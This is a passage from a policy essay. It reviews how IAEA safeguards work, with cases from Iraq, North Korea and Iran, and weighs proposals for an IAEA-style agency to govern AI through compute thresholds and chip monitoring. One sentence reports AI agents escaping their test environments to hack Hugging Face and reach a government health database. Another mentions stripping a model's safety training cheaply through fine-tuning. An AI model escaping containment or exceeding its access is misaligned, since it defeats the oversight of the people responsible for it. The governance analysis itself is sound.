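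Analysts in Vienna then compare the declaration with reports from exporting countries, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and sometimes intelligence from member governments. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion for each country, usually that it found no sign of anyone diverting declared material from peaceful use.

The Director General takes any problem to the Board of Governors, which has 35 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. By majority vote, the Board can find that a country has broken its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withhold technical help and suspend a country's membership rights, but only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise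 force, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

### The significant quantity

Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so the agency uses a threshold called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, where the share is at least 20 percent. It is 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less.

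The basic calculation is

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 110 kg left, but inspectors measure 107 kg. The missing 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity. It could easily be measurement error if the plant's measurements are typically off by 3 kg, but it needs an explanation if they are typically off by only half a kilogram.

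Large plants make this much harder. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at an older plant, at Tokai, after 25 years of operation, and later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kg. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of building bombs, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. At such plants the agency relies heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are almost always on site.

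The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The goal is a year for low-enriched uranium, but about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, because a government could quickly turn it into a weapon.

### Where the power to inspect comes from

The IAEA's right to inspect a country's nuclear plants comes from a separate safeguards agreement with that country, not from the country's membership. India, Israel and Pakistan are long-standing members but accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. More countries have agreed to safeguards than have joined the agency. According to the IAEA, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force in June 2025, while Wasil and colleagues put the agency's membership in 2024 at 178.

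For its first decade the agency had few such agreements. In 1959 Japan asked it to apply safeguards to three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a research reactor, the first request of its kind. The agency's first general rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. Even after the agency extended those rules, safeguards applied only to items that a supplier or the country itself had put under them, so a government could have one reactor under inspection and an uninspected one next door.

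The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, changed this. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their conditions. Since 1992 they have generally required a customer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, although they made an exception for India in 2008 at American urging.

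The inspectors' work expanded mainly because governments wrote it into a treaty and into sales contracts. The agency's competence in the 1960s probably made that decision easier, but it did not give inspectors the right of access. A country that wants reactor fuel also has a practical reason to let inspectors in, whatever it thinks of them.

North Korea's case tests whether membership matters. The country joined the IAEA in 1974 and the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples and found that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to examine two waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993. In June 1994, after the Board cut off most technical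 help, North Korea left the agency.

After North Korea left the IAEA, the agency held that the safeguards agreement was still in force, because the country had signed it as a party to the NPT. Inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex for more than eight years after the withdrawal, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The following month, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

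The IAEA's legal right to inspect North Korea clearly survived the loss of membership. But the inspectors stayed at Yongbyon largely because of an October 1994 agreement with the United States, under which North Korea froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. North Korea never let the agency settle how much plutonium it had made earlier. Taiwan is a clearer example of inspections outlasting membership. It lost its place in the IAEA after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, and inspectors have worked there ever since, under an arrangement that includes the United States, which supplied Taiwan's nuclear technology and fuel.

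### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The agency caught North Korea's false declaration soon after failing badly in Iraq. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without reporting anything wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had spent billions of dollars trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors had not entered. Iraq had put its large-scale equipment at another site, Tarmiya.

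The earlier findings on Iraq had been close to the truth, since the declared material was still there. But governments wanted to know whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb, and they could not learn that from a correct account of its declared uranium.

The agency responded by changing what it looked for. Inspectors began to wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to pick up particles too small to see, which can reveal enrichment years later. Analysts made more use of satellite images and intelligence. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its production of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for another building on a site where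 they are already working.

The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 states, or 73 percent of those without nuclear weapons, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had neither.

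Even with a protocol, inspectors have to know where to look. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Libya's secret programme came to light in 2003 through Western intelligence and talks with the United States and Britain. Neither country had a protocol in force at the time, so these cases show the weakness of the older agreements more than they test the protocol.

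### What the agency covers now

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,300 facilities. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. More than a third of that goes to safeguards, and the United States pays about a quarter of the total. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, tabulated the conclusions the IAEA drew for 2024.

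| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement without a protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
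| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | None |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | No sign of diversion at selected facilities |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items stayed in peaceful use |

The 15 countries without a conclusion have an old version of the small quantities protocol, which frees countries with very little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. The Board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions for countries that keep it, though a year earlier it still drew one for all 15. During 2024 four countries updated their protocols and two, Bolivia and Saudi Arabia, gave theirs up. The threat of going without a conclusion may have encouraged some of them, but the agency had been asking countries to make these changes for nearly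 twenty years, and Saudi Arabia had its own reasons because it plans to build reactors.

These counts overstate how much of the dangerous material inspectors see. Nuclear-armed states own more than nine-tenths of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The five that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) let the agency check only facilities it selects from those they offer, a total of ten in 2024. Nearly every country participates in the IAEA, but the agency mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not acquiring them.

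### Iran, before and after the bombing

After the revelations of 2002, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and in 2006 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

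While the protocol still applied, inspectors visited Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA's chief told the Board in a statement that they had found man-made uranium particles at each. The agency spent years asking Iran to explain the particles. In November 2024 the Board requested a full assessment, which the agency delivered in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

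Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began. Iran had declared the plant to the agency only on 12 June, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran suspended cooperation under a new law at the end of June, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran and the agency then signed an agreement in September 2025, and by November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities, according to an IAEA statement (2025) by the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi. But a new war broke out in February 2026. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum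 on ending it, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran still did not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, and by September the fighting was escalating again.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that at a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access.

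By November the agency could verify very little. Its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power reactor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a report in which the agency told member states it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted. It did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

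The stock at issue is large. Before the attacks Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, then in significant quantities it came to

440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

This agrees with the figure of ten weapons in Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The agency believes more than 200 kg, or nearly five significant quantities, is still at one site. It aims to check such material about once a month but has not seen any of it for a year and a half.

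Iran says the attacks made normal inspections impossible. It also says the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose new targets. On 29 November its nuclear chief ruled out inspections under threat of attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Grossi replies that no technical obstacle prevents a return, and the agency has suggested starting with gradual steps.

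Iran's fear about targeting is reasonable, since it is at war with a government that receives the inspectors' reports. Any inspectorate faces a version of this problem, because a precise account of where a country keeps its most valuable equipment would also help someone destroy it. But the fear does not explain why Iran failed to account for the particles at the three sites for years before the bombing.

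### The planned American agreement with Saudi Arabia

Conditions set by nuclear suppliers gave the IAEA much of its access, and suppliers can relax those conditions. On 22 July 2026 President Trump announced an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. American law requires such an agreement before the United States can export reactors and fuel, and Congress still has to review this one. The Saudi agreement does not require a promise not to enrich uranium or acceptance of the Additional Protocol, both of which were in the United States' 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates.

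The US-Saudi nuclear deal has its own inspection terms instead of the Additional Protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* describes them from a text that the two governments sent to the agency for its Board's approval. Inspectors could go anywhere on a declared site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. The Additional Protocol has the same notice periods but also gives inspectors access to places that a country has not declared.

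If the Saudi terms had applied in Iraq, inspectors could have entered the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, because Tuwaitha was a declared site. But they would have had no quick way into Tarmiya, where Iraq had put its large-scale equipment.

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, warned in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that the deal could give Saudi Arabia sensitive technology without adequate verification. The crown prince has said his country would seek a bomb if Iran got one. According to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026), Grossi said in September that the terms came close to the protocol. In November he called them "a very satisfactory outcome".

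Grossi's view is defensible. The terms go further than the NPT requires, and Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first power reactors, so it could have bought elsewhere with no extra inspections. However, Grossi is running for UN Secretary-General, and the United States could veto the candidacy. Grossi may well have given the same opinion without that ambition, but governments asked to accept the full protocol now have a reason to wonder whether the agency's standards depend on who is selling the reactor.

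### When powerful states do not wait

Israel and the United States did not need the Board's finding of June 2025 to decide on war. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, and under the agency's procedure the Board still had to report to the Security Council, which it did not do for another 15 months. Two earlier attacks did not depend on the agency's findings either. In March 2003 the agency's chief, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search teams later confirmed that the agency had been right. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert without first telling the IAEA. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very probably been a reactor, and the Board reported Syria to the Council, which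 took no action.

Being ignored over Iraq does not seem to have hurt the agency's standing. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei in 2005, and in 2006 the Security Council acted on its reports about Iran. A record of being right can evidently add to a body's standing even when the most powerful state disregards its findings.

The two Iranian referrals better show what a finding can achieve by itself. In both 2006 and 2026 the agency reported that Iran had failed to cooperate with its inspectors, and the Board referred the matter to the UN Security Council. Russia and China let the Council act in 2006, but in 2026 they joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers new action unlikely. Iran's position had also changed, because by 2026 it had been attacked in two military campaigns.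 But most of the difference came from what the permanent members wanted, which better inspections would not have changed.

Governments had found one way round the veto. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, the old UN sanctions would return after a complaint from any of the main parties unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could block that vote. Like the WTO's rule for adopting rulings, this made the veto work against the country that had broken its promises. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions came back, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them. The procedure could formally restore the sanctions because all the permanent members had accepted it ten years earlier, when they still agreed about Iran.

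Sanctions have not brought the inspectors back, and satellite images are a poor substitute. The agency has had no access to North Korea since 2009. It can still report, as Grossi did in November, that the country is extending its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but it cannot measure the plant's output. In Iran, bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Before the attacks the agency estimated Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium at 440.9 kg, and it now has no reliable figure.

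## The IAEA as a model for an AI organisation

People have continued to propose the IAEA as a model for AI despite its troubles in Iran. The works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) show that legal scholars were discussing an AI agency along these lines by 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The idea became prominent in 2023, and its supporters have meant quite different things by it.

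### From an agency to a framework

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed an international authority that would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they released their models. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, which would exempt smaller companies.

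A few weeks later António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one. In July he told the Security Council that a new UN body might draw on the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation or the UN's climate science panel. The first carries out inspections, the second writes technical rules and the third assesses research, so Guterres was endorsing a new organisation more than any particular design.

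*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigns different functions to four possible institutions: a commission to assess the science, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. It cites the IAEA as one precedent for the governance organisation. It also cites the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose normal supply of reactor fuel fails, as a precedent for the partnership.

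Belfield's version is the most detailed. An International AI Agency would write standards for frontier AI, check companies and data centres against them, and help countries share the benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT's export rules, members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Belfield's agency would look at individual firms and facilities, as the IAEA does, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would certify whole countries.

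The calls made in September 2026 were less specific. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat running for UN Secretary-General, said that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the American and Chinese presidents should cooperate on it. Her interview, in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), mentions no plan for an agency. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week later the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that frontier AI should be licensed.

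At the same meeting, Altman asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to check one another's commitments, which is closer to the IAEA's work. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) does not report either of them calling for a new agency, although Altman had called for one three years earlier.

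Guterres had also changed emphasis. In November 2026 he asked for an AI risk management framework within a year, starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic rules for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he mentions nuclear energy only alongside aviation and medicine, as technologies whose makers had to earn the public's trust.

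### Inspection, safety standards and shared benefits

People who want an IAEA for AI may want inspections, safety standards or help with peaceful uses. The IAEA does all three, with very different powers for each. Its inspectors have a legal right to enter sites, but only to check on nuclear material. National regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to run.

The IAEA publishes safety standards for reactors, but governments can mostly choose whether to follow them, and it sends safety teams only to countries that invite them. It had published such standards for years before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but had no power to make the Soviet Union change its reactors. Belfield blurs the distinction between safeguards and safety standards by comparing agreed methods of testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". Much of what people want from an AI agency is safety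 testing, but the IAEA has far less authority over safety than its reputation suggests.

The IAEA's statute also requires it to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and it helps poorer countries with, for example, cancer treatment and crop breeding. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that countries could get access to safe, advanced AI if they agreed to regulate it strictly or to restrict its military use.

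An AI model useful enough to persuade countries to join an organisation may also be useful enough to help with an attack. Nuclear aid had the same problem, as India's 1974 nuclear test showed. AI aid is safer in one respect when countries use the model over the internet, because the provider can cut off their access, but it cannot take back a copy of the model's weights.

### How researchers use the comparison

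Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control the bomb, and others study deterrence, international agreements or domestic regulation of nuclear power. Most of those that discuss the IAEA as a model stress its limits. They point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies do much of the work on AI, that the technology changes faster than institutions do, and that governments disagree about the risks. Many recommend combining parts of several organisations.

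Hatz defends the comparison between nuclear technology and AI, arguing that two technologies need not be very similar for people to learn about one from the other. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for describing rivalry between great powers, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Any AI plan that froze the current ranking of countries would look just as unfair to those behind.

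This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives less support for building the agency, because inspectors would have to work around the differences between uranium and software that historians can learn from. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the review cannot show what researchers in general think of the analogy.

An IAEA-style agency for AI would work only if governments roughly agreed on the danger and the leading powers accepted the arrangement. Inspectors would also need something they could count, and someone would have to be able to act on their findings.

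### Agreement on the danger

The fear that governments shared after Hiroshima in 1945 did not save the Baruch Plan. The IAEA opened only in 1957, after the Soviet Union and Britain had built their own bombs, and many of its founders were at least as interested in nuclear power as in controlling weapons. Critics of the analogy object that nothing has given governments a similar fear of AI, but this history suggests that shared fear mattered less to the IAEA's founding than the objection assumes.

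Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models will produce evidence on the points where they disagree. Concern has certainly grown. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health database.

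The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, still worry about different things. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reported that President Trump told the General Assembly the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in". Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that summer's AI conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, found little interest there in the risk of AI escaping human control. He thought cooperation against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

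Inspectors need a precise definition of what they are looking for. IAEA inspectors can establish that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but an AI inspectorate cannot look for "unsafe AI" until governments have agreed on what it is.

### Something to count

A trained model is a computer file, so anyone can copy it and inspectors cannot weigh it. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and how easily people can build AI into other systems.

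Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and the objection to a ban is very strong because no agency could watch every user. Belfield proposes the narrower task of monitoring the training of the largest models, which takes buildings, electricity and specialised chips on a scale that is hard to hide. Writing in 2024, Belfield thought the largest training run of 2030 could draw five gigawatts, about as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

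An AI agency could therefore use computing power in roughly the way the IAEA uses its significant quantity. The length of a training run is

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per day).

Early American rules on frontier AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would need about a month and one with 1,000 would need about eight years, so inspectors could safely ignore the smaller one.

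To find the chips, Belfield suggests giving each one a unique identity and recording every sale in a register, from the factory to the data centre. The agency could then send puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would respond late, and the delay would also show roughly how far away the chip was. Inspectors could visit the largest sites and open a few racks to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

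Inspectors can still learn less from chips than from plutonium. Chips give off no radiation, and counting them does not reveal what they are doing, since the same data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes security hardware that could certify how many operations a training run used without revealing anything else about it. But such hardware would mostly have to go into new chips, and the old ones will stay in use for years.

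### A threshold that moves

The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold for decades. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, the operations needed after t years to match a model that first took 10²⁶ are

10²⁶ × 10^(−t/2).

After four years, a training run that took 2.9 million chip-days at the start would take 29,000, or about a month on 1,000 chips. Inspectors could then no longer safely ignore a data centre of that size.

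The same effect applies to smuggled chips. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and similar chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If they had all gone to one place, the original run would have taken them a year and a half. Four years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under a week.

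*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that experts lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less computing power. This would eventually require the agency to inspect thousands of ordinary data centres. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it still covers only the few largest systems. The agency would then stop checking for abilities that had seemed dangerous a few years earlier. A rising threshold is probably the only one an agency could manage, but it would do little more than give governments time to prepare for those abilities to spread.

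### Models that anyone can download

Counting chips does little to control a model once its developer has published the weights. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The safety training in such models is also easy to undo, and keeping weights private does not fully solve this problem. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's paid customization service to remove a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

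Gomes concludes that restricting open models would push people towards sources nobody monitors, and prefers safeguards in the chips, overseen by a body that works somewhat like the IAEA. The argument against restrictions is persuasive, but the case for chip safeguards is less persuasive for small models, because safeguards in data-centre chips would not affect a model running on someone's laptop.

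The IAEA can take about a month to detect missing plutonium, but thousands of people can copy an AI model on the day it is released. An AI agency would therefore have to test a powerful model before its developer released it.

### Private developers

Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, while companies build most frontier AI. This difference matters less than critics suggest, because private companies own many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, including most of Japan's. The safeguards agreement binds the government, which must make sure that inspectors get in. An AI treaty could work the same way, and Belfield estimates that it would need to cover only five to ten large companies.

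Commercial secrecy is the harder problem. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield proposes to reassure AI companies by having inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips. That would protect the companies' secrets, but inspectors would learn only whether the monitoring equipment worked, not whether the model was dangerous. Someone would still have to test the model itself, which companies guard more closely than their buildings.

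### Someone to act on a finding

The IAEA's findings matter partly because countries that sell uranium and reactors act on them. Under Belfield's chip agreement, countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would do the same. They would have more leverage over their customers in one respect, because AI developers need new chips every few years to keep up, while a country can run a reactor for decades. A threat to stop selling would worry big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

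It would not worry the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. According to figures that Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China had about 15 percent. An agency that every country except these two joined would cover only about a tenth of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

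China could still lose access to foreign chips, even though the United States already restricts chip sales to it. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they reach through partners outside China. The countries that host those data centres could make access depend on an agency's findings, and could let inspectors see some Chinese training runs without entering China. If these countries pressed hard, however, they would give Chinese companies another reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

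Some critics add that the IAEA has failed and is therefore a poor model. Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The two sides judge it by different tasks. The IAEA has a good record of establishing what happened to declared nuclear material, but it could not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

Nobody designed the IAEA to restrain the leading nuclear powers, which choose which of their facilities it may visit. Since the most advanced AI development takes place in the United States and China, an AI body that closely copied the IAEA would carry out its most thorough inspections in the countries least likely to build a dangerous model.

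### A bargain the leading powers would accept

The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest not to acquire any. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers see a common benefit in restraint.

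American officials currently oppose global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting, France wanted countries to write common rules within the UN, while Russia's representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

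These positions undermine Belfield's plan in particular. Belfield expected the agency to consist of the United States and its allies but not China, because China was angry about chip controls and Western countries feared espionage. Such a group would have covered more than three-quarters of the computing power. Without the United States it would cover very little, and the chip agreement would lose its most important supplier.

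Graylin found more interest in China than Belfield might have expected. Several people he spoke to in Shanghai in July 2026 brought up an IAEA-style international standard for safety evaluation without prompting and supported it. He called this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he encountered. At one session, speakers argued that countries could accept one another's test results and agree on how to describe and report AI incidents without having the same laws. They cited a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding accidents at sea, which worked although neither side trusted the other.

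These were informal conversations with an unstated number of people, and supporting a common test is much easier than letting foreigners inspect a data centre. The same people doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. Graylin also sets out the sceptical view that China gives up little by making such offers and could gain international approval for its censorship rules if "safety" came to include them. He thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives, but that shared tests would still be better than none. That seems right, provided the tests cover specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and exclude political content.

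The United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They may therefore accept shared definitions and warnings well before they accept inspectors.

### An agency before its treaty

The IAEA opened in 1957, thirteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and gave the agency's inspectors wider access. Belfield finds this encouraging because an AI agency could also start small, with joint testing of models and common standards, and begin inspecting data centres much later.

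In the IAEA's early years, its inspectors learned how to measure nuclear material and write reports that several governments would accept. The United States let them practise on some of its reactors, and during the 1960s it began handing over to the IAEA its own inspections of reactors and fuel it had exported. When diplomats drafted the NPT, they could assign inspections to an organisation that already knew how to do them.

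The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectorate. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 and the convention still has no inspectors.

The IAEA's early work did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel is widely thought to have built one by the end of the decade. The agency had no right to inspect the plants where these countries made the material for their bombs. It got wide access only after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that other countries should accept inspections.

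Governments can also create an agency and a treaty together. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, which soon had access to military sites and private chemical plants. By 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. The founders did not need a decade of modest outputs first, though they had a few years to prepare, and relations between the main powers were unusually good after the Cold War.

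Starting an AI body early is therefore sensible if its first job is to develop tests, agree on what counts as an incident and train people who could later become inspectors. This work doesn't require a treaty, and it would save time if the United States and China ever wanted one. But the body would be weak until then, and the IAEA's timetable is a poor guide to how long it could wait. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about three-million-fold in thirteen years. That rate may well not last so long, but even a much smaller fall could put today's most advanced abilities within reach of far more data centres than any agency could inspect.

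## The World AI Cooperation Organization as a test case

Belfield wanted an AI agency to start with joint testing and common standards and gain wider powers later. WAICO started by collecting signatures instead, and had 38 by November 2026, although its founding agreement did not yet seem to be in force. The Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force began with far fewer members, so if a larger membership gives a body more authority, WAICO should gain authority faster than they did.

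### From a speech to 38 signatures

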